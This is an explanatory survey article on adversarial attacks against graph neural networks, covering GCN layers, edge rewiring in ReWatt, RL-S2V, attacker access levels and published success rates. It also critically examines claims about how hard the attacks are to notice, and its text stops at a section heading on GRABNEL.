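# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks by edge rewiring, influence maximisation and restricted black-box access

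## How graph neural networks classify and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about things from their properties and their connections to one another. The data form a graph, in which the things are nodes and the connections are edges between pairs of nodes. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the model err. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) give the examples of fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade a credit-scoring system, and spammers who create fake followers so that a platform will spread their false news more widely.

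*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. It found that a few changes were enough to lower accuracy sharply. This was not obvious beforehand, because a prediction that rests on many nodes might be harder to upset, but the experiments suggested that a change to one node can spread to many others. The attacker in that study could use the model's training labels, and later researchers asked how much an attacker could do with less. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReWatt, which moves edges and learns from the model's predictions. GF-Attack needs only the graph and its features, and InfMax picks the nodes to alter by treating the attack as a problem of spreading influence through a network.

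### Graphs and the two classification tasks

A social network can be represented as a graph in which each account is a node and an edge joins two accounts that are friends. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the degree matrix $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, listing what the network's operator knows about that account, such as its age or the number of links it posts in a day.

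Node classification means labelling the nodes of one graph when only a few labels are known. For example, a platform whose staff have marked a few hundred accounts as spam or ordinary may want to label all the others. In graph classification, each label applies to a whole graph, and the model learns from many labelled graphs. A graph might represent a discussion thread, with participants as nodes and an edge between two people if one has replied to the other. The label is the forum the thread came from.

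### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The victim model is the trained GNN under attack. In most of this literature it is a graph convolutional network (GCN), the design that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

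The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node and starts out as $X$. The layer first gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that the node keeps part of its own value; this turns $A$ into $\tilde A = A + I$ and raises every degree by one, which gives $\tilde D$. Multiplication by $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. For a node $i$ with degree $d_i$, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write this step as

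$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,h_i + \sum_{j} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,h_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. Next comes the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which recombines the features. Its entries are the model's parameters, learned in training and the same for every node. Last, the function $\sigma$, usually ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone.

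Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and replace the final ReLU with a softmax, which turns each node's numbers into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known labels.

The matrix $\hat A$ is the model's graph filter, which mixes the features of nearby nodes. It has no learned parameters, so anyone who has the graph can compute it. An attacker who cannot see the weights therefore still knows how the layer mixes features.

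### A worked example

Suppose three accounts form a path, 1–2–3, and the only feature is the number of links each account posts in an hour, which is 6, 1 and 0 respectively.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X = \begin{pmatrix}6\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

With self-loops the degrees are 2, 3 and 2. Node 1's new value is

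$$\frac{6}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot 3}} \approx 3 + 0.41 = 3.41.$$

Suppose the weight is 1, which leaves each node's number unchanged, and the classifier marks any account above 3 as spam. It flags node 1 but not nodes 2 and 3, which score 2.78 and 0.41.

Now the owner of account 1 befriends account 3. Every node then has degree 3, counting self-loops, and node 1's value becomes $(6+1+0)/3 \approx 2.33$, so the account is classified as ordinary even though it still posts six links an hour. The new edge adds a 0 to the sum and cuts the weight on the account's own 6 from a half to a third. Node 2 also drops to 2.33, although the new edge does not touch it, because both of its neighbours now have a higher degree.

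The choice of edge matters. If the spammer had deleted the edge to node 2 instead, node 1 would have had no neighbours and kept its full 6. Adding one neighbour to a node that already had a hundred would barely have changed its value, since the new neighbour would contribute only a small share of the sum.

A deeper network lets an attacker influence a node from farther away. After $k$ layers, a node's value depends on the features of every node within $k$ steps of it, as Wu and colleagues point out. In a two-layer version of the example (weights still 1), node 3's feature has a coefficient of one sixth in node 1's value before anyone adds an edge. Someone who controls only account 3 can therefore shift the prediction for account 1.

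### Variants and whole-graph classifiers

Three relatives of the GCN recur as victim models:

- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaces the fixed neighbour weights with weights that a learned function computes from the two nodes' features, so the graph alone no longer determines the mixing.
- The jumping knowledge network (JK-Net) of Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, combines a node's values from all the layers at the end, where a GCN uses only those of the last.
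- Simple graph convolution (SGC), from Wu and colleagues, drops the ReLU between layers, which collapses $K$ layers into $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^{K} X \Theta)$ with a single weight matrix $\Theta$.

To classify whole graphs, a model needs one more step, which condenses all the node values into one row. The classifier that Ma and colleagues attack has three GCN layers without self-loops, followed by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value that any node has for each feature. An ordinary neural network then turns the result into a label. A change to one node's value can affect the label only if it alters one of those maxima, so a change that is enough to relabel an account may not relabel the thread.

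### The Laplacian and its second eigenvalue

The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix $L = D - A$. Its eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lx = \lambda x$ has a non-zero solution $x$, summarise how well the graph holds together. To see why, give each node $i$ a number $x_i$. Then

$$x^{\top} L\,x = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

which is small when neighbours have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because the sum vanishes if every node has the same number. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that zero occurs as an eigenvalue once for each separate piece of the graph.

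The second-smallest eigenvalue is called the algebraic connectivity. It is the smallest value the sum can take when the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. If two dense groups of friends are joined by a single friendship, everyone in one group can be given the same positive number and everyone in the other the same negative number. Only the edge between the groups then adds to the sum, so the eigenvalue is close to zero. Ma and colleagues therefore interpret it as a measure of how hard a graph is to split, with a larger value meaning that more edges have to be removed.

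For the path above, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. Adding the edge that saved account 1 turns the path into a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, which triples the algebraic connectivity from 1 to 3. Deleting either edge of the path would have reduced it to zero. Changing a single edge has the same kind of effect in a large graph, though a much smaller one, and a defender who tracked these numbers might notice it.

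Wu and colleagues show that the GCN's filter $\hat A$ equals the identity matrix minus a Laplacian rescaled by node degree, computed on the graph with self-loops. An edit that shifts the eigenvalues of this Laplacian therefore also shifts those of $\hat A$.

### The citation datasets

Most experiments on node classification use three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Each node is a document, and each edge is a citation with its direction ignored. A node's features record which words the document contains, and its label is the document's class. The accuracies below come from Kipf and Welling, who also trained the same kind of network without the graph.

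| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Labelled nodes for training | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| GCN accuracy | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy without edges | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

These graphs are sparse. The average degree is about 4.0 in Cora, 2.8 in Citeseer and 4.5 in Pubmed, so one false citation makes up a large part of a typical document's neighbourhood. The edge counts also vary between studies. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer. An attacker allowed to change 1% of Citeseer's edges can therefore make 47 changes by one count and 36 by the other.

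Ngo and colleagues also measured the effect of a single edge at this scale by running six published attacks on a GCN, with 50 correctly classified target nodes per trial. With one edge added or removed per target, the best attack caused errors on 32.1% of targets in Cora, 34.5% in Citeseer and 35.9% in Pubmed. A naive baseline that chose edges from degrees and features, without using a model, caused errors on between 10.9% and 15.2%. The targets were a deliberate mix of easy and hard cases, so the rates do not carry over to the average document. Surprisingly, one edge does at least as much damage in Pubmed as in Cora, although the edges add under eight points of accuracy in Pubmed and 26 in Cora. The two studies trained on different splits of the data, but the accuracy a model gains from the edges seems to be a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to changes in them.

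### When the attack happens and whom it is meant to hit

An evasion attack changes the input after the victim model has been trained. A poisoning attack changes the data on which the victim model is then trained. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula. The attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat G$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_u,\, y_u\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

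Here $V_t$ is the set of nodes under attack, $y_u$ is the label of node $u$, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that falls as the model $f$ misclassifies those nodes. The attack is evasion when $G'$ is the original graph and poisoning when $G'$ is $\hat G$. Poisoning is harder to solve because every candidate change also changes the trained parameters $\theta^*$.

Zügner and colleagues doubt that evasion is realistic for node classification. The test nodes are usually part of the graph during training, even though their labels are hidden, so an operator who receives an altered graph would retrain the model on it. The objection is weaker when a trained model classifies new material, such as discussion threads. Retraining also did not protect the model in the one-edge tests by Ngo and colleagues, where Zügner's attack, Nettack, caused errors on 29.6% of Cora targets as an evasion attack and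 on 33.5% when the model was retrained on the altered graph.

A targeted attack on node classification aims to cause errors on a chosen set of nodes, while an untargeted one aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes. The usual score is the misclassification rate, the share of nodes or graphs that the victim model labels wrongly. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which edit the target node itself, and influencer attacks, which edit only other nodes. The owner of account 3 above was in the position of an influencer attacker. In graph classification, a targeted attack instead aims to force one particular label, and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong label.

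### What the attacker changes, and how much

An edge flip adds an edge that is absent or deletes one that is present. Rewiring deletes one of a node's edges and connects that node to a different node instead, which amounts to two flips and leaves the total number of edges unchanged.

Feature changes leave the graph's edges intact. In Cora and Citeseer, each feature is 0 or 1, and flipping one is like adding a word to a document or removing one. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived the best feature change for a GCN without ReLUs whose features can take any value. In that change, each node's share grows with the square root of its degree (self-loop included). The model's weights determine only which combination of features to change, so an attacker can calculate the nodes' shares from the graph alone.

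Node injection adds new nodes whose features and edges the attacker chooses. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker needs permission to modify existing edges or features. Injection is more practical because anyone can open a new account.

The budget is the most edges, nodes or feature entries the attacker may change. Zügner and colleagues count edge flips and feature flips together and require that

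$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the altered matrices and $\Delta$ is the budget. Ma and colleagues instead let the budget grow with the graph, as a fixed percentage of its edges. Either way the budget limits only the number of changes, and how easily a defender could spot them is a separate matter.

Even a small budget leaves a vast number of options. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes where an edge could be flipped, and about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly to see which way the prediction moves, as one can with the brightness of a pixel. Much of the ingenuity in these attacks goes into searching the possible flips, and how well an attacker can search depends on what the attacker can see.

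### What the attacker sees

Attackers differ in whether they have access to the victim model's parameters, training labels and predictions. Jin and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has everything, including the parameters. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has the training labels but not the parameters, and can use the labels to train a surrogate model and plan the attack on it. Their black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels, but has the graph and the features and can query the victim model. Each query requests the model's prediction on one input, and may return a full set of class scores or, as for ReWatt, only the predicted label.

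Other researchers define "black-box" differently. The strictest setting in use is restricted black-box access, in which the attacker has the graph and the features but no parameters, labels or predictions. GF-Attack uses this setting, and the more recent *PEANUT* (2026), an evasion attack that injects nodes under a budget, comes close to it. Without the victim model's predictions, an attacker cannot check whether a change has worked before committing to it.

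## How ReWatt fools graph classifiers by moving edges

ReWatt, an evasion attack on graph classification, learns by trial and error which edges to move. It takes this approach from an earlier attack, RL-S2V, which adds or removes edges one at a time.

### RL-S2V learns which edges to flip

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, treated an attack as a game that a program learns to play by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to raise the total. In their method, RL-S2V, the state of the game is the graph as altered so far, an action is one edge flip, and the game ends after a fixed number of flips. The last flip earns 1 if the victim model now gives a wrong label and −1 if it still gives the right one, and every earlier flip earns 0.

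The program learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the final reward for making flip $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. The best possible $Q$ satisfies

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the flip. Once the program has a good estimate of $Q$, it simply makes the flip with the highest value.

A graph of 400 nodes has 79,800 pairs, and scoring every pair before each flip would be slow. RL-S2V therefore picks the two ends of the edge one after the other. It scores every node as a possible first end, then scores every node again as a partner for the one it picked, which takes about 800 scores. A GNN called structure2vec (the "S2V" in the name) computes the scores from the current graph, so a policy learned on some graphs also works on others.

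Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V on a task with a known right answer, counting the separate pieces of a graph. They generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three pieces and trained a structure2vec classifier to count them. The attack was not allowed to change the true count. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the classifier's accuracy was between 92.6% and 97.9%, depending on its number of layers. RL-S2V lowered this to between 49.5% and 61.0%, while random flips left it at 73.6% or more. The attack did about as well on new graphs for which it could not query the classifier, lowering accuracy to between 44.7% and 60.0%. Dai and colleagues call this setting a "restrict black box attack", but it is not restricted black-box access, because the attacker has already learned from the classifier's answers on other graphs. RL-S2V had little success against a five-layer classifier on graphs of 15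 to 20 nodes, where accuracy stayed at 91.3%, probably because five layers reach across most of such a small graph.

RL-S2V also works on node classification. Dai and colleagues used it to delete a single edge within two steps of each target node in Cora, which reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion would have reduced it to 70.7%, so RL-S2V came close to the largest possible drop. On nodes it could not query, it achieved a little more than half of the possible drop.

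### The rewiring operation

An edge flip always changes the number of edges, and a flip that joins two distant parts of a graph can change its overall shape. Dai and colleagues had already remarked that befriending someone you share no friends with would look suspicious. To disturb the graph less, Ma and colleagues defined a rewiring as an ordered triple of nodes. The second node must be a neighbour of the first, and the third must be exactly two steps from the first, so the first and third share a neighbour but have no edge between them. The attack deletes the edge between the first and second nodes and adds one between the first and third.

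If four accounts form a path, 1–2–3–4, the rewiring (1, 2, 3) deletes edge 1–2 and adds edge 1–3, which turns the path into a star with account 3 at its centre. Before the change, accounts 1 and 3 had one friend in common, account 2. Deleting edge 1–2 leaves them with none. The two-step rule therefore does not always prevent the suspicious friendship that Dai and colleagues described.

The graph still has four nodes, three edges and a total degree of six, but the individual degrees change from 1, 2, 2, 1 to 1, 1, 3, 1. In every rewiring, the first node keeps its degree, the second loses an edge and the third gains one. Ma and colleagues claim only that the total stays the same, but the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) wrongly states that ReWatt preserves "the degrees of the nodes". The error matters for noticeability because a defender who compared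 each account's number of friends before and after the attack would find that two had changed.

To keep every node's degree unchanged, an attacker would have to swap the ends of two edges, for example by replacing $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack on graphs with several types of node. The attack pairs each edge deletion with an addition so that the target node keeps its degree, but the degrees of the nodes at the other ends change.

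### How the attacker learns which edges to move

ReWatt's budget is $K = p\,|\mathcal E|$ rewirings, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of edges and $p$ is a small fraction. For a discussion thread with 400 edges and $p = 3\%$, $K$ is 12. At each step the attacker

1. picks an edge of the current graph,
2. picks one end of that edge as the first node, which makes the other end the second, and
3. picks the third node from those two steps away from the first.

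It then makes the change and queries the victim model for the new label. If the label differs from the one the model gave the original graph, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, it continues from the altered graph until the budget runs out. Every graph it continues from still has the original label, so Ma and colleagues could treat each one as a new graph to attack, and the choice of the next rewiring depends only on the current graph $s_t$.

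The probability of a rewiring $a_t$ is the product of the probabilities of the three choices:

$$p(a_t\mid s_t) = p_{\text{edge}}(e_t\mid s_t)\; p_{\text{first}}(v_{\text{first}}\mid e_t, s_t)\; p_{\text{third}}(v_{\text{third}}\mid v_{\text{first}}, e_t, s_t).$$

The attacker has its own two-layer GCN, separate from the victim model, which computes a vector for each node and one for the whole graph. For each choice the attacker makes, a small neural network turns these vectors into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One network scores each edge using the vectors of its two endpoints and the whole graph. Another scores each possible third node using that node's vector and the attacker's earlier choices. Since the networks score one candidate at a time, they can handle graphs of any size.

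The reward after each step is

$$R(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label has changed,}\\ -1/K & \text{if it has not.}\end{cases}$$

An attack that succeeds at step $M$ therefore receives a total reward of $1 - (M-1)/K$. With $K = 12$, that is 1 for success at the first step and 0.08 at the twelfth. A failed attack receives −1. These rewards teach the attacker to prefer short attacks, whereas RL-S2V always uses its full number of flips and gets no feedback until the end.

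ReWatt learns by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities directly instead of estimating a $Q$ function. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* gives the basic form of the update. If $\Theta$ stands for the attacker's parameters, $\pi_\Theta$ for the probabilities they produce and $J$ for the expected total reward, then

$$\nabla_\Theta J = \mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\Theta \log \pi_\Theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

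Choices made in attempts with a high total reward become more likely. Dai and colleagues had tried a method from this family for RL-S2V but found Q-learning more stable.

### What a rewiring does to the eigenvalues

Ma and colleagues argue that rewiring is hard to notice because it tends to change the eigenvalues of the Laplacian $L$ only slightly. If $x$ is a unit eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ equals $x^\top L\,x$, the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the values of $x$ at the edge's two endpoints.

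An attack changes $L$ to $L + \Delta L$. If the eigenvector stayed as it was, the eigenvalue would change by

$$\Delta\lambda \approx x^\top \Delta L\, x.$$

This is a first-order estimate, which is accurate when the change to the graph is small. Adding an edge between $j$ and $k$ puts one more term, $(x_j-x_k)^2$, into the sum, and deleting an edge takes one out. A rewiring does both:

$$\Delta\lambda \approx (x_{\text{first}}-x_{\text{third}})^2 - (x_{\text{first}}-x_{\text{second}})^2.$$

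The later conference version, *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives this as a term for the added edge minus a term for the deleted edge. The 2019 version gives the same quantity as a product, $(2x_{\text{first}}-x_{\text{third}}-x_{\text{second}})(x_{\text{second}}-x_{\text{third}})$, which is harder to interpret.

The result should be small because the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. Each term also tends to be small when $\lambda$ is small. The squared differences over all the edges add up to $\lambda$, so neighbours then have similar values, and so do nodes two steps apart.

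For the second eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity $\lambda_2$, a short calculation gives a firm limit. Since $\lambda_2$ is by definition a minimum of this sum, the old eigenvector can only give a value at or above the new $\lambda_2$. The estimate is therefore a ceiling on the true change. If $m$ is a neighbour that the first and third nodes share, then

$$(x_{\text{first}}-x_{\text{third}})^2 \le 2\left[(x_{\text{first}}-x_m)^2+(x_m-x_{\text{third}})^2\right] \le 2\lambda_2,$$

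so no rewiring can more than triple the algebraic connectivity. For a new edge between nodes $d$ steps apart, the same reasoning gives a factor of $d+1$, which is why long-range edges can do more. There is no similar protection against a fall, and $\lambda_2$ can drop all the way to zero.

For the path 1–2–3–4, $\lambda_2$ is 0.586 and its eigenvector is (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653). For the rewiring (1, 2, 3), the estimate is

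$$(0.653+0.271)^2-(0.653-0.271)^2 \approx 0.707.$$

The true change is smaller, since the resulting star has $\lambda_2 = 1$. The table compares it with other changes to the same path.

| Change to the path | Estimated change in $\lambda_2$ | True change in $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire (1, 2, 3) | +0.707 | +0.414 |
| Delete edge 1–2 | −0.146 | −0.586 |
| Add edge 1–4 | +1.707 | +1.414 |
| Add edge 1–3 | +0.854 | +0.414 |
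| Rewire (2, 1, 4) | +0.707 | −0.586 |

The rewiring (1, 2, 3) changes $\lambda_2$ less than deleting edge 1–2 or adding edge 1–4. But adding edge 1–3 alone has exactly the same effect as the rewiring, so the benefit here comes from the short distance and not from pairing an addition with a deletion.

The last row is a more serious problem for the argument, because the estimate predicts a rise in $\lambda_2$ but the true value falls to zero. The rewiring (2, 1, 4) is valid, since node 4 is two steps from node 2, but it disconnects node 1 by deleting its only edge. A rewiring can't disconnect the graph if the second and third nodes are neighbours, because the first node can still reach the second through the third, but ReWatt's definition doesn't require them to be neighbours. A rewiring is likely to change the small eigenvalues less than a long-range flip would, but this isn't guaranteed.

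Ma and colleagues make a similar claim about effective graph resistance. This measure treats each edge as an electrical resistor of one ohm and adds up the resistance between every pair of nodes. The 2019 version prints the formula as $|\mathcal V|\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of nodes, but the standard formula sums the reciprocals:

$$R = |\mathcal V|\sum_{i\ge 2}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}.$$

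The eigenvalues always add up to the total degree, so rewiring cannot change the quantity as printed. With the standard formula, the path has a resistance of 10. The rewiring (1, 2, 3) lowers it to 9 and adding edge 1–4 lowers it to 5, while the rewiring (2, 1, 4) makes it infinite. The 2021 version omits the formula. In their review, Jin and colleagues write that it is "proved" that rewiring affects both measures less than adding or deleting edges, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

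### Success rates

Ma and colleagues tested ReWatt on three datasets of social networks. REDDIT-MULTI-12K contains 11,929 discussion threads with 12 possible labels, and REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains 4,999 threads with 5 possible labels. IMDB-MULTI contains 1,500 networks of actors who appeared in films together, each labelled with one of three genres. The Reddit graphs are much larger and sparser than the IMDB graphs. They average 391 nodes and 457 edges in the 12K set and 509 nodes and 595 edges in the 5K set, while the IMDB graphs average 13 nodes and 66 edges.

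The ReWatt experiments used 90% of the graphs in the Reddit datasets to train the victim model, 8% to train the attacker and 2% to test the attack. For IMDB-MULTI, the split was 50%, 30% and 20%. In REDDIT-MULTI-12K, the attacker's 8% is about 950 graphs, so with a budget of 3% of the edges, one pass through them can take about 13,000 queries. A later attack, GRABNEL, is designed to need far fewer.

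The success rate is the share of test graphs whose predicted label changes within the budget. It isn't quite a misclassification rate, because a change from a wrong label to the right one also counts. RL-S2V got two edge flips for each ReWatt rewiring, since a rewiring alters two edges.

| Attack and budget | REDDIT-MULTI-12K | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWatt, 1 rewiring | 14.4% | 8.99% | 22.3% |
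| RL-S2V, 2 flips | 9.46% | 4.49% | 2.00% |
| ReWatt, 2 rewirings | 21.6% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| RL-S2V, 4 flips | 18.5% | 16.9% | 6.00% |
| ReWatt, 3 rewirings | 23.4% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| RL-S2V, 6 flips | 21.1% | 18.0% | 3.33% |
| ReWatt, 3% of edges | 36.5% | 27.0% | 22.6% |
| ReWatt without the two-step limit, 3% | 42.8% | 30.3% | 23.6% |
| Random rewiring, 3% | 21.6% | 16.9% | 1.66% |

On the Reddit data, ReWatt's lead over RL-S2V is slight. The rates for REDDIT-MULTI-5K fit a test set of 89 graphs, so 8.99% against 4.49% would be 8 graphs against 4, and the two attacks tie with larger budgets. The rates for REDDIT-MULTI-12K fit about 222 graphs, so ReWatt's lead there would be 32 graphs against 21 with one rewiring and 52 against 47 with three. Larger budgets also favour ReWatt because it can check after every rewiring and stop as soon as the label changes, while RL-S2V has to make all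 its flips first. Ma and colleagues give no error margins, and differences this small could easily be chance.

On IMDB-MULTI, ReWatt changed the label of about 67 graphs out of 300 with one rewiring, against 6 for RL-S2V. The reason is unclear. RL-S2V could in principle copy any of ReWatt's attacks, since a rewiring is two edge flips, so the problem must lie in what it learned. Ma and colleagues suggest that RL-S2V is biased towards adding edges, because two nodes picked from a sparse graph rarely have an edge already. That explanation fits the Reddit graphs, where fewer than 1% of node pairs have an edge. But a typical IMDB graph has 66 edges among 78 pairs, so the bias there should be towards deletion.

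The paper's other explanation for ReWatt's advantage over RL-S2V is that ReWatt gets a reward after every step. With a budget of one rewiring, however, ReWatt, like RL-S2V, gets only a single reward of 1 or −1. RL-S2V did worse with six flips than with four, which suggests that it had not learned the task well. Poor tuning of RL-S2V could produce the same gap.

ReWatt's success rate on IMDB-MULTI hardly rises with the budget. One reason may be that the attack needs nodes that are two steps apart, and very dense networks have few of them. If every node is connected to every other, there are none, and the attack can't rewire any edges. The percentage budgets also allow few rewirings on graphs this small, since 3% of 66 edges is about two.

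The comparison with random rewiring is stronger evidence that the attacker learns something useful. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K with a 3% budget, ReWatt succeeded on 36.5% of graphs and random rewiring on 21.6%. ReWatt often stops early, so Ma and colleagues also ran a random attacker that made the same number of rewirings as ReWatt on each graph, and it succeeded on 9.45%. ReWatt also changed the victim model's internal summary of the graph more than this random attacker did, even on graphs where the predicted label stayed the same. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the failed attacks were making progress but ran out of budget.

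Replacing the $-1/K$ penalty with a fixed −0.5 per step lowered the success rate on REDDIT-MULTI-12K from 36.5% to 31.1%, but on IMDB-MULTI only from 22.6% to 21.6%. The smaller drop on IMDB-MULTI makes sense, because when the budget is one or two rewirings, $-1/K$ is already close to −0.5 or −1.

With a budget of 3%, dropping the two-step limit raised the success rate on all three datasets, including by 6.3 percentage points on REDDIT-MULTI-12K. With a budget of 1%, though, the limited version did better on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, with a success rate of 11.2% (10 graphs) against 5.6% (5 graphs). The unlimited version has more options to choose from, which also gives it more to learn.

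These figures are from the 2021 version. Some rates were slightly different in the 2019 version, for example 38.7% instead of 36.5% for the 3% budget on REDDIT-MULTI-12K.

### Connectivity after the attack

Ma and colleagues tested whether rewiring changes graphs less in practice than adding and deleting edges. They took the REDDIT-MULTI-12K graphs that ReWatt had attacked successfully and applied the same number of edge additions and deletions to the original versions. The original graphs had 2.6 separate pieces on average, compared with 3.02 after rewiring and 5.2 after the additions and deletions. Only 20% of the graphs had more pieces after rewiring, against 87% after the additions and deletions.

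Reddit threads break apart easily. The average thread has 391 nodes and 457 edges, only 67 more than the minimum needed to connect the nodes, so many edges are the only link between two parts. A rewiring can cut such a link, as (2, 1, 4) did in the path, but it can never join two separate pieces, because the third node is always in the same piece as the first. The average increase of 0.42 pieces must therefore come entirely from the 20% of graphs that broke up further, which gained about two pieces each.

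It is less clear whether the comparison applies to RL-S2V. Adding an edge never splits a graph, and deleting one creates at most one new piece. The attack used for comparison must therefore have deleted at least 2.6 edges per graph on average to raise the number of pieces from 2.6 to 5.2. Yet Ma and colleagues describe RL-S2V as an attack that mostly adds edges to sparse graphs. The test shows that rewiring splits graphs less often than a mixture of additions and many deletions, but an attack that mainly added edges might hardly split them.

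The eigenvalues gave a similar result. For each eigenvalue, Ma and colleagues computed the average relative change,

$$r_{\lambda_i} = \frac{|\lambda_i^{\text{original}}-\lambda_i^{\text{attacked}}|}{\lambda_i^{\text{original}}},$$

and divided the figure for additions and deletions by the figure for rewiring. In most cases the ratio was well above 1, so rewiring had changed the eigenvalues less. This supports the general argument but says little about algebraic connectivity in particular. A graph in several pieces has $\lambda_2 = 0$, which rewiring can't raise and for which the relative change is undefined. The 2019 version states that the work considers only connected graphs, which is hard to square with an average of 2.6 pieces.

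ReWatt's changes can also cluster around one node even when the eigenvalues stay stable. In the two Reddit graphs that Ma and colleagues examined closely, every rewiring involved the node with the highest degree. In *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that ReWatt also concentrated its changes around a single node when they ran it on a small molecule with a budget of 20% of its edges. They consider such changes noticeable. A defender who monitored the most connected accounts might well catch them. Later researchers have proposed measures of noticeability other than eigenvalues.

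### Molecules and poisoning

Ma and colleagues left molecules out of their experiments, although graph classification is often used on them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and many arrangements of bonds are impossible. For example, a carbon atom can form four bonds, so one that already has four single bonds would gain an impossible fifth if it became the third node of a rewiring. A chemist would notice the error at once, even if the eigenvalues had barely changed. Small changes to a social network are less likely to produce such obvious abnormalities. Ma and colleagues suggest that someone with the right expertise could forbid impossible structures during the attacker's training, but they leave this to future work.

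According to *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (Dineen, Haque and Bielskas, 2021), ReWatt is also a poor fit for poisoning. It changes one given graph as little as possible, whereas someone poisoning a training set must choose which graphs to alter and can alter those few heavily. Their attack learns to choose the graphs and inserts a random cluster of ten nodes into each. In tests on artificial graphs such as circles and stars, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy only modestly more than choosing the graphs at random.

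## How GRABNEL and TIRBA attack with a limited number of queries

ReWatt and RL-S2V must train on other graphs before attacking their targets, which uses most of their queries. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* that companies hosting machine-learning models often charge for each query. Making many queries also raises the risk of detection, and the attacker needs other graphs that resemble the target to train on.

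GRABNEL also queries the victim model, but it starts afresh on each target graph and needs no prior training on other graphs. TIRBA, published in July 2026, uses reinforcement learning to inject a single node.

### How GRABNEL chooses the next change

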